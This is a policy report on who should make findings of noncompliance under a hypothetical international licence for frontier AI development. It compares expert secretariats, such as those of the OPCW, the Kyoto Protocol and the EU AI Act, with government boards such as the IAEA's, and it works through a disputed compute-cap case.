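# Who Decides That a Frontier AI Licensee Is in Noncompliance

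## What a noncompliance finding is and what makes one good

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. An international licence for frontier AI would be permission from an international body for a developer, the licensee, to develop such a system above a set limit, such as a cap on the computing used to train it. Developers without a licence would have to stay below the limit. The licensee's home state is the government with jurisdiction over it, which may also support it with money, land or contracts. Licences would mean little unless somebody could make a finding of noncompliance, which is a formal decision that a licensee has broken the terms of its licence.

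*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes what a licence might contain in the United States. A developer acquires hardware, trains a model and deploys it to users, and a regulator could license any or all of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The conditions would cover security against theft, tests for dangerous abilities during training and before release, and monitoring afterwards. An international licence would work the same way, except that a body run jointly by governments would set the conditions and could suspend or revoke the licence.

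No frontier AI licence of this kind exists in December 2026. The closest thing is a call to consider an institution that might one day run one. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had been signed by 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, on 21 September. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. None of these powers would let the institution find anyone in breach or take anything away from them. The United States and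 China, where most of the plausible licensees work, had not signed by 22 September, and neither had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

France did sign a later text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), whose signatories are six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Those authorities would also oversee compliance, with independent evaluation, so judgment would remain at the national level. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the commitment lacks force.

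### The steps of a decision

"Deciding noncompliance" sounds like a single act, but it runs together at least six:

1. Detecting a signal. A power meter, a chip count or a whistleblower suggests that something is off. A signal proves nothing yet.
2. Establishing the facts. Someone works out what happened: how many operations ran, on which machines, for what purpose.
3. Judging that the facts break a rule. Someone reads the licence, compares it with the facts and declares a breach. This is the finding itself.
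4. Choosing a consequence, from a warning up to revocation.
5. Hearing an appeal against the finding, the consequence or both.
6. Restoring the licence, once someone is satisfied that the fault is gone.

One body need not do all of this, and in several industries none does. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the work is divided in shipping. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, audits how well states apply its rules but cannot enforce them. Other countries do that in their harbours, where they can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines and airports, and may declare a "Significant Safety Concern", but each country decides for itself whose planes to admit. The United States runs its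 own check on whether other countries meet the international standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. After a Metrojet airliner crashed in Sinai in 2015, Britain decided on its own to stop flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a nuclear violation to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do about it, often slowly.

Some AI proposals instead have nearly the same bodies establish the facts, judge them and impose the first consequence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that an international network of government AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

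Joining the finding and the choice of consequence into one step saves time, because a case can stall at every hand-off. But if a finding leads straight to revocation, a board that does not want to revoke has a reason not to find noncompliance, whatever the evidence. When someone else chooses the consequence, the judges can find a breach and leave the argument about punishment for later.

### Why a state-backed licensee makes the judging political

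Detection and fact-finding can go wrong, but engineers on opposite sides can at least argue about the same meter readings. Judging noncompliance, however, assigns blame. An ordinary company bears that blame itself, but when a government has staked money or military plans on the licensee, a finding against the licensee is also a finding against that government's programme, and a suspension gives the programme's competitors time to gain ground.

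Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would carry out the largest training runs. A body that found such a project in breach would be making a finding against the governments taking part in it.

Rivals gain from a finding whether or not the licensee did anything wrong, so their votes to condemn deserve as much suspicion as the home state's vote to acquit. Trager and colleagues argue that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over nuclear power. The nuclear-armed states all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, which made the nuclear agency easier to govern. With AI, some states might use inspections to learn what a rival's best firms can do. Trager and colleagues also say that the powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes,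 but how far an agency could rely on that interest is uncertain. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister summed up the American president's position as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition."

The home state also has power over the process because the data centre is on its territory. It can delay inspectors, classify records, or leave the machines running after a finding, so even a correct finding may have no effect if the state rejects it outright.

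### When a country holds the certificate

So far in this report the licensee has been a company, but Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify state jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects". Each state would license large models, the firms that train them and big data centres. The organization would check whether the state had written the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also withhold specialised chips from those jurisdictions. Belfield similarly proposes an International AI Agency that would certify national regimes, and states without its certificate could not import advanced chips.

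The main reason for the design is secrecy. International inspectors inside a leading laboratory would probably learn its algorithms and training methods, which could then spread. National regulators already have a claim to see this information.

Under jurisdictional certification, a finding is about whether a government's regulator noticed a violation and acted on it, whereas under a company licence it is about what one developer did on one set of machines. A state would not lose its certificate over a single oversized training run by itself, but it might if its regulator ignored the run. Losing the certificate would hurt every AI company in the country, including those that kept the rules. A wrong finding would therefore do more damage than under a company licence, and any board would have good reason to hesitate before finding a state in noncompliance.

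Trager and colleagues expect domestic regulators to respond quickly to violations. That is plausible for an ordinary firm, but much less so for one sponsored by the regulator's own government, which would be inspecting itself. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the nuclear agency, who compared its inspections to an elevator company's and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator would be less credible. Their partial answer is that the new organization could monitor firms directly if the state concerned requested it, though the states with the most to hide would be the least likely to do so. Under their proposal, the state would still impose any legal penalties.

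### Speed, impartiality, buy-in and the two errors

A good procedure for making findings needs three qualities, and they do not come together easily.

Speed is the time from the first evidence of a breach to a finding that has effect. If a finding has no effect until an appeal is decided, that time includes the appeal. Smith thinks speed may be the most important attribute of any AI regulator. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the most capable systems took months to train, so a procedure that takes a year will often produce its finding after the model has been trained, when someone may already have copied it.

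A finding is impartial to the extent that it depends on the evidence and not on who the accused is. A simple test is whether the same file would lead to the same finding under a different developer's name. If a developer from one country would be found in noncompliance and a developer from another would be cleared on the same meter readings, the procedure is partial, even if each hearing looked fair.

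Buy-in is the willingness of governments, including the losing side, to join the regime, accept its findings and act on them. It depends partly on which governments stay. Trager and colleagues consider a strong form of their scheme that requires states to write the trade restrictions into their own law to keep their certificates. They warn that the exit of one key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. A home state with a large market can threaten to leave.

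Winning the home state's acceptance often slows a finding. The state is more likely to accept the result if it gets a full hearing, its own experts and a right of reply, but each of those takes weeks.

A procedure can also get the answer wrong in two ways. It can miss a breach, which lets a forbidden model go ahead and teaches other licensees that the limit is not strictly enforced. Or it can make a false finding against a licensee that complied, which halts lawful work, helps rivals and gives the home state a legitimate grievance. With the same evidence, guarding harder against one error means accepting more of the other, and the burden of proof sets the balance. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should have to prove whether a model is dangerous. Righetti, one of the researchers they review, assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, while Miotti and Wasil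 would make developers supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The same choice arises for licence breaches. When the evidence is unclear, requiring the accuser to prove a breach leads to missed breaches, while requiring the licensee to prove compliance leads to false findings.

### The test case

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these trade-offs, a company backed by its home state holds a licence that caps any training run at 10²⁷ operations, where an operation is one elementary arithmetic step by a chip. The cap is about fifty times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Metering at the data centre gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, with a standard error of 0.15 × 10²⁷. The company replies that 0.4 × 10²⁷ of these operations were safety testing, not training, which would put the training run at 0.9 × 10²⁷, under the cap.

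The first dispute is over the measurement. The estimate is two standard errors above the cap. If the errors follow a bell curve and nobody has other information, the chance that the true total exceeds the cap is about 98%. That precision is reasonable by present standards. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act recognise two ways of estimating training compute, one from the hardware and the other from the model's architecture. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, either must be accurate to within 30%. A 30% margin around 1.3 × 10²⁷ would run from 0.91 to 1.69 × 10²⁷, which includes the cap.

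The meaning of "training" is in dispute too. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a compute limit should count only pre-training, the first large run over the data, or also later enhancement and the computing spent on running the model. Safety testing mostly consists of running the model. If the drafters of the licence left the word undefined, both sides can defend their reading in good faith. There is also a plain question of fact underneath, namely whether the 0.4 × 10²⁷ really went on safety tests. The answer to these questions moves the odds a long way:

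| Safety testing left out of the count (× 10²⁷) | Estimate of training (× 10²⁷) | Chance that training exceeded the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 98% |
| Half of what the developer claims (0.2) | 1.1 | 75% |
| All of what the developer claims (0.4) | 0.9 | 25% |

Better meters would not settle whether the developer is in breach, because that also depends on whether the licence exempts safety testing and whether the developer is telling the truth. If every operation counts toward the licence limit, clearing the developer would almost certainly miss a breach, but if safety testing is exempt and the developer's claim is true, a finding of breach would be wrong three times out of four. A judge who wanted to be 95% sure of a breach would have to reject nearly all of the developer's claim, because excluding even 0.06 × 10²⁷ operations lowers the probability of a breach below 95%.

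The case goes to a board of 15 states. The home state and three allies always vote no, and five rivals always vote yes, so neither bloc has the eight votes needed for a simple majority. The other six states are unaligned and vote on the evidence, but they may disagree in good faith about what "training" means.

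## Findings by an independent secretariat or expert panel

In the test case, nine of the board's 15 votes are fixed before any member reads the case file. One remedy is to have the finding made by people who do not represent governments, either the secretariat's own staff or a panel of outside specialists.

How well this works depends on practical arrangements. Someone has to choose and pay the experts. The experts need access to the site, records and witnesses, and may need intelligence that only governments hold. They also need a standard of proof, which is how certain they must be before recording a conclusion, and permission to publish their conclusions. Their report needs a legal status, either as the finding itself or as evidence on which somebody else makes the finding.

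Governments tend to prefer the weaker status. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, report to a board of governments, which decides. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, provides a detailed record of what can happen between report and decision. All 193 member states sit in its Conference, a smaller group sits in its Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

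### How the OPCW's staff came to name attackers

During the Syrian civil war, a Fact-Finding Mission from the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish that chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations to identify those responsible. The team held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in October 2017, and the team closed.

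According to the OPCW (2018), eleven countries then asked for a special session of the Conference, and more than the required 64 members agreed. Britain, with the support of 30 other countries, proposed making the secretariat responsible for attribution. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, the Conference voted down five amendments and passed the proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The treaty requires two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions, so the proposal passed with 77%. If abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62% and it would have failed.

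The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria wherever the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical use was at least likely and the joint OPCW-UN team had not reported. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, created an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019, a year after the vote.

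According to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the team and its supporting staff came from 13 countries, including Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Belgium. None of the 13 was a permanent member of the Security Council. Team members could not take instructions from any government, and they signed secrecy agreements. The Fact-Finding Mission had by then counted at least 39 incidents, and the team chose nine to investigate first, based on the number of casualties, the type of chemical and the chance of learning more. Governments had limited the mandate to attacks in Syria but left the team to identify who was responsible.

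The team's weak point was access, because it could not compel anyone to hand over evidence and the government of Bashar al-Assad refused to let it into Syria. It worked from outside the country with laboratory analyses, satellite images, videos, interviews and whatever member states chose to share. For its fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, the OPCW (2026) team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. It consulted nine outside experts, and its work included more than 40,000 simulated trajectories for the gas cylinder. The team also examined the claim that Assad's opponents had staged the attack, for example by placing an old cylinder at the scene by hand.

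The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible, based on sufficient and reliable information, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Its reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and the public versions omit some names and passages. The team also preserves its files for a UN body that prepares prosecutions.

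None of these reports is a finding of noncompliance, because the team has no authority to make one. The team establishes who did what and leaves the Council and the Conference to decide whether that conduct broke the treaty and what should follow.

| Attack | Report published | Time since the attack | Who the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah (three attacks), March 2017 | April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian air force |
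| Saraqib, February 2018 | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force |
| Douma, April 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian air force |
| Marea, September 2015 | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian air force |

Much of the delay came before the team existed or before it took up the case, but the investigations were also slow. The Kafr Zeita investigation lasted from March 2024 to December 2025, and the Douma investigation took about two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

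### From report to suspension

Only the Ltamenah report led to a penalty, which came about a year later. The team published the report on 8 April 2020. On 9 July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still held, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. On 14 October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. As in 2018, the proposal would have fallen short of two-thirds if abstentions had counted. The organisation had not suspended a member's rights before, since its founding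 in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

The suspension came 49 months after the attacks. Governments took about 15 months to give the secretariat the mandate, the secretariat took a year to build the team, and the team investigated for less than ten months. Governments then took just over a year to act on the report. If the secretariat's report had itself been the finding of noncompliance, most of that last year would have been saved. A standing team with a mandate from the beginning would have saved more than two years.

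After the suspension, Syria remained a member with all its obligations, but Assad's government went on refusing to cooperate until he fled in December 2024. The new government opened sites and records. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only when the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure. In November 2025 the Conference let the Council restore them earlier because of Syria's progress, stating that this "does not create any precedent" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still open, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

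### Russia's objections and the replies

Russia has never accepted that the secretariat may name perpetrators. It argues on legal grounds that attribution changes the treaty, which requires the amendment procedure in Article XV, not a vote in the Conference. It also argues that only the Security Council may assign guilt to a state. Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, warned that any member whose policy became inconvenient could be next.

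Orakhelashvili (2020), a British-based lawyer, reaches much the same view in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* without relying on Russia's politics. He concedes that the treaty describes the organisation's tasks broadly, but argues that verification means checking whether a state has told the truth about the weapons it possesses, while attribution means determining what the state did in a particular battle. He also cites the International Court of Justice, which has held that a properly conducted vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks.

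In its 2018 decision, the Conference relied on the clauses that charge it with overseeing the treaty and reviewing compliance. It also argued that Syria could not have used chemical weapons if it had declared and destroyed them all, so use is evidence of possession. This argument weakens Orakhelashvili's distinction, because a state that uses sarin it never declared has also made a false declaration. His point about the limits of a vote is harder to dismiss. An AI licensing treaty could avoid this dispute by granting the power to attribute breaches from the start, before any government knows whose developer will face it first.

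Russia's main complaint about the evidence is that the team never visited the sites and relied on partisan sources. Its paper for the Council, *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use* (2020), objected to unnamed witnesses and governments. It added that the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas, had handed over samples in a third country months after the attacks, so nobody could be sure where the samples came from. It also argued that others could have copied Syria's sarin recipe, because Syria had given it to the OPCW on joining the treaty.

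Some of Russia's criticism is fair. In *SNHR Welcomes the Outcome of the Fifth Report* (2026), the Syrian Network for Human Rights, one of the groups Russia called partisan, describes itself as a primary source for all the team's reports. But the team worked remotely because Syria refused it entry. Russia's remedy, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2022), was that the Fact-Finding Mission's own members should collect all evidence on site. If applied strictly, that rule would let an accused state defeat any investigation by closing its border.

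Douma was a harder case for the secretariat. An inspector, Henderson, had suggested that someone placed the gas cylinders there by hand, which would have pointed away from the Syrian air force. Al-Bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019) reports the OPCW's explanation that his suggestion came too close to saying who was responsible, which the Fact-Finding Mission could not do, and that it had passed his report to the new attribution team. The article notes that it might seem odd for a mission to be free to discuss cylinders dropped from the air but not cylinders placed by hand. Russia used the affair to argue that the secretariat protected its experts' independence only when they reached the conclusion it wanted. The attribution team later blamed the Syrian air force for Douma, but an organisation that settles a disagreement among its experts by referring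 to their mandate will struggle to persuade anyone who already distrusts it. Publishing the dissent with the reasons for rejecting it would have done less damage to the OPCW's credibility.

Assad's fall allowed an unusual check on the secretariat's work. In June 2026 the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's declaration, which bore out the secretariat's long-standing judgment that the old one was incomplete. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that teams also recovered bombs of types compatible with those used in the attacks. Both the new government and the network have reasons to blame Assad, but undeclared weapons sites are hard to fabricate. Russia has not changed its position. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) reported that Russia's representative told the Council in October 2025 that the organisation had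 no right to say who used chemical weapons. The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported that Moscow's envoy warned after the 2018 vote that the organisation's future was in question. Seven years later Russia was still objecting but remained a member, so the loss of support led to bitter division rather than withdrawal.

### The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, teams of experts reviewed each country's emission figures and accounting systems every year. Governments nominated the experts, the climate secretariat chose each team, and nobody reviewed their own country. The team first tried to resolve any problem with the country concerned. If the problem remained and involved a mandatory rule, the team listed it as a "question of implementation". It then went to a compliance committee,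 whose enforcement branch decided whether the country was in noncompliance.

The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee had ten members. Governments elected them, but they served in a personal capacity and needed legal experience. Under rules the parties adopted in Montreal in 2005, a finding without consensus needed the support of three-quarters of the members voting, including a majority of those from countries with emissions targets and a majority of those from countries without them.

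The formula for allotting seats tended to give countries with targets four of the ten. With everyone voting, the three-quarters rule alone would have let any three members block a finding. The double majority also required a majority of each group, so two of the four members from countries with targets could block one, while it still took three of the other six. The countries that could face a finding therefore had more protection, which probably helped them accept the procedure.

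The parties had also fixed the consequences in advance. A country that exceeded its target would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime. A country whose accounting did not meet the requirements would lose its right to trade emissions until it fixed the problem. The branch could not negotiate the penalty, so its members only had to decide whether a country had breached the rules.

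The branch acted quickly on Greece, suspending it from emissions trading in April 2008, less than four months after the reviewers' report came out in late December 2007. Greece fixed its accounting and regained the right to trade that November. The branch also suspended Croatia in 2009, Bulgaria in 2010, and Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in 2011, and all of them later regained the right. Trading was worth money, and each government had the power to fix its problems.

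The Kyoto Protocol cases all concerned accounting, relied on data from the accused country itself, and involved no great power. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and so never faced the penalty of 1.3 times its excess emissions. Kyoto therefore shows that experts can quickly make findings against middle-sized states on technical faults, but it is weak evidence that they could do the same against a powerful state on something it cares about.

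### Watching AI developers now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a standing staff the power to find frontier developers in noncompliance. The act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who are selected by the European Commission but may not take instructions from anyone. When the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or meets the act's criteria for "systemic risk", it can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. The alert gives the Commission evidence, but the Commission decides whether to act on it. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

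The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, so as of December 2026 those powers are four months old. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. No government votes on the finding, not even the developer's home government, which for many of the largest developers is the United States. The procedure therefore avoids the board's fixed votes, but it applies to a foreign developer only because the developer wants to sell in Europe. An international licence would have to apply to developers in their home countries.

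A newer arrangement gives outside evaluators strong access by having them work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

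These evaluators see far more than the OPCW's team saw of Syria before 2025, and they see it while the work is under way. But they are there at the company's invitation, which it can presumably decline to renew. A licensing body could instead make residence a condition of the licence and choose the evaluators itself. The secretariat should also receive the unredacted report at once, with redactions only in the public version. Delaying publication does little harm, but delaying the report to the secretariat gives the licensee time to finish training.

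### How impartial are the experts?

Experts who take no instructions from governments can still depend on them for money. Orakhelashvili records that the OPCW planned to use voluntary contributions to cover about €1.3 million of the cost of its attribution work in 2019. Shulgin said that year that sponsors were in effect hiring investigators to reach the conclusions they had ordered. In 2022 he also complained that paying for part of the work from the regular budget forced states to fund work they rejected. The first charge is more serious, and compulsory funding answers it because a sponsor that cannot withdraw its money has less influence over the result. An AI body could go further and charge every licensee a fee in proportion to the computing it is allowed to use.

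Appointments are harder to insulate from political influence. Governments choose the OPCW's Director-General, who oversees recruitment for its attribution team. The OPCW managed to keep nationals of the great powers off that team, but doing the same in AI would sacrifice expertise, because a large share of the people who can audit a frontier training run have probably worked for a handful of American and Chinese companies or in laboratories close to them. The Kyoto Protocol's approach may suit AI better. It uses mixed teams and bars reviewers from reviewing their own country, and an AI version could also bar them from reviewing a former employer.

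An independent secretariat would depend most on national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They note that information from intelligence agencies is harder for third parties to verify. In a dispute between AI powers, the agencies with the best information about a licensee would often belong to rival states. A secretariat could reasonably start an inspection because of such information, but it should not base a finding of noncompliance on it, because the accused cannot challenge evidence it is not allowed to see.

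The other methods reduce this dependence but don't end it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing, and how it is divided between training and running models, as things inspectors can check today or soon. It adds that inspectors cannot tell what a computation was for from power meters and bandwidth monitors fitted to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues think most of the chip and sensor methods can be circumvented until engineers solve a list of technical problems. For now, a secretariat that wants to know the purpose of a computation must rely heavily on the developer's own records and staff.

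### The experts and the test case

Suppose the secretariat in the test case has resident evaluators and the company cooperates. The evaluators recheck the meters, compare them with the chips' logs, rerun a sample of the declared work and interview the engineers. Suppose this leaves the estimate for the whole run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations but cuts its standard error from 0.15 × 10²⁷ to 0.05 × 10²⁷. The evaluators can also establish how much of the 0.4 × 10²⁷ operations claimed as safety testing was in fact used for it.

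| Safety testing that the evaluators confirm (× 10²⁷) | Chance of a breach if every operation counts | Chance of a breach if safety testing is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.2 | Above 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.4 | Above 99.9% | 2% |

In the first two rows, the company is over the cap on either reading of "training", so the experts' work would settle the case and leave a board little to judge. The meaning of the word affects the outcome only if the company has told the truth about nearly all its safety testing.

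If the home state keeps the evaluators out, they must decide how much weight to give an unsupported claim. The OPCW's team faced this problem when it considered the Assad government's account of Kafr Zeita but could obtain no concrete information to support it. Under the same approach, the evaluators would give no weight to the company's figure of 0.4 × 10²⁷ and would rely on the original meter reading, which gives a 98% chance of a breach. A truthful licensee would then have a strong reason to open its records, although one guarding real military secrets might accept a false finding instead.

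If the company's claim holds up, the experts can narrow the dispute further by determining whether any of the safety testing changed the model, for instance because engineers used the results to retrain it. Operations that changed the model look like training under almost any definition. For the rest, somebody has to say what the cap was meant to limit. If the cap is a proxy for how capable a model can become, there is a good case for excluding tests that only ran the model. If the drafters wanted a number that inspectors could check without asking about anyone's purposes, every operation should count. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can verify that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, but that whether this rule serves its purpose needs a separate analysis.

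Kyoto's enforcement branch faced a dispute of this sort with Croatia. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to the base-year emissions used to calculate its allowance, relying on an earlier decision by the parties to the parent climate convention. The dispute was over whether that decision applied under the protocol, not over the quantity. The branch held that it did not apply. Croatia appealed to the full membership in 2010 and withdrew the appeal in 2011, before the governments had ruled. Ten individuals had decided a question of treaty interpretation against a state, and the state eventually accepted the decision. But Croatia had far less power to resist than the home state of a frontier AI developer would have.

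A secretariat without the branch's authority can still keep disputes over interpretation from delaying its report of the facts. The report can give the result under each reading, as the table does, and leave the choice of reading to whoever makes the finding. Better still, licensees could ask for a ruling on doubtful terms before a run begins, as taxpayers in many countries can before a transaction. The company in the test case would then have known, before using 0.4 × 10²⁷ operations on its safety tests, whether they counted.

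## Votes by a board of governments

In most international bodies, governments decide whether a secretariat's report leads to a finding of noncompliance. The best-documented example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that countries do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons, and its Board of Governors decides whether a country is in noncompliance. Several AI proposals, including Belfield's, take the IAEA as their starting point.

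### Who sits on the Board

Thirty-five states sit on the Board, and each has one vote. The nuclear powers' advantage comes from how states get their seats.

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. These designated states hold 13 seats. The General Conference, which includes every member state, elects another 22 with regional balance in mind. An elected state serves two years and must then sit out a term. A designated state serves one year, but the Board can designate it again immediately, so the leading nuclear states can keep their seats indefinitely.

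*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the bargaining behind this formula. During the drafting in 1956, India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation". By 1969 the United States itself was describing the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members". Reform has been slow. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add two elected seats, partly to help Africa, but elected no African country at that session. In 1999 it approved enlarging the Board from 35 seats to 43, but according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, two-thirds of all members must accept the change before it takes effect, and they had not done so by 2026.

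Reserving board seats for the most advanced states would suit AI less well than it suits nuclear inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states without nuclear weapons have to put all their nuclear material under inspection, so the recognised nuclear powers mostly judge others. On an AI board, the reserved seats would go to the licensees' home states, so the accused developer's government would usually be among the judges.

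### How many votes a finding needs

Published accounts disagree about the vote threshold. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a Washington research institute, puts it at two-thirds of the 35 members, or 24 votes, but the resolution it describes passed with 23.

Article VI requires a two-thirds majority for the budget and a simple majority of those "present and voting" for other questions. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* extend the two-thirds requirement to a few other matters, such as appointing the agency's head, reopening a question the Board has already decided and changing the rules. Noncompliance is not one of them, although the Board could add it by a simple majority. As at the OPCW, abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the proposal. A finding of noncompliance therefore passes if two-thirds of the governors attend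 and more vote yes than no. If three states voted no and the rest abstained, four yes votes would be enough.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that noncompliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), by a former head of the agency's inspections department, divides this process into five steps. The last three (the finding, the call for a remedy and the referral to the Security Council) can happen together or one after another. The Statute sets no deadline for the referral.

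The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. The staff may not take instructions from any government, but the Director General works under the Board's authority and needs two-thirds of its votes to be appointed.

The rules do not make the Board slow. Any of its members can call for a meeting, normally at 72 hours' notice.

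The safeguards agreements that NPT members sign let the Board act before inspectors find a finished bomb, which they are unlikely ever to do. Under paragraph 19 of the standard text, the Board may report a state when inspectors are "not able to verify" that none of its nuclear material has gone into weapons. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act even when it could not prove diversion.

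On Carlson's reading, the phrase does not let the Board presume guilt because it lacks information. The Board must usually find diversion more likely than not, and it must give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself. But if a state has failed to declare nuclear material, the state must show that the omission had nothing to do with weapons. If a state refuses to cooperate, the Board can find it in noncompliance for that alone, without deciding whether it diverted anything.

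Carlson counted only six states that the agency had reported for noncompliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He also found no agreed definition of noncompliance.

### Iran, 2003 to 2026

The Board has found Iran in noncompliance twice. The first case began in early 2003, when inspectors started to investigate Iran's undeclared nuclear work. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had breached its obligation to comply. Goldschmidt writes that the Board did not act on the breach mainly because Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections.

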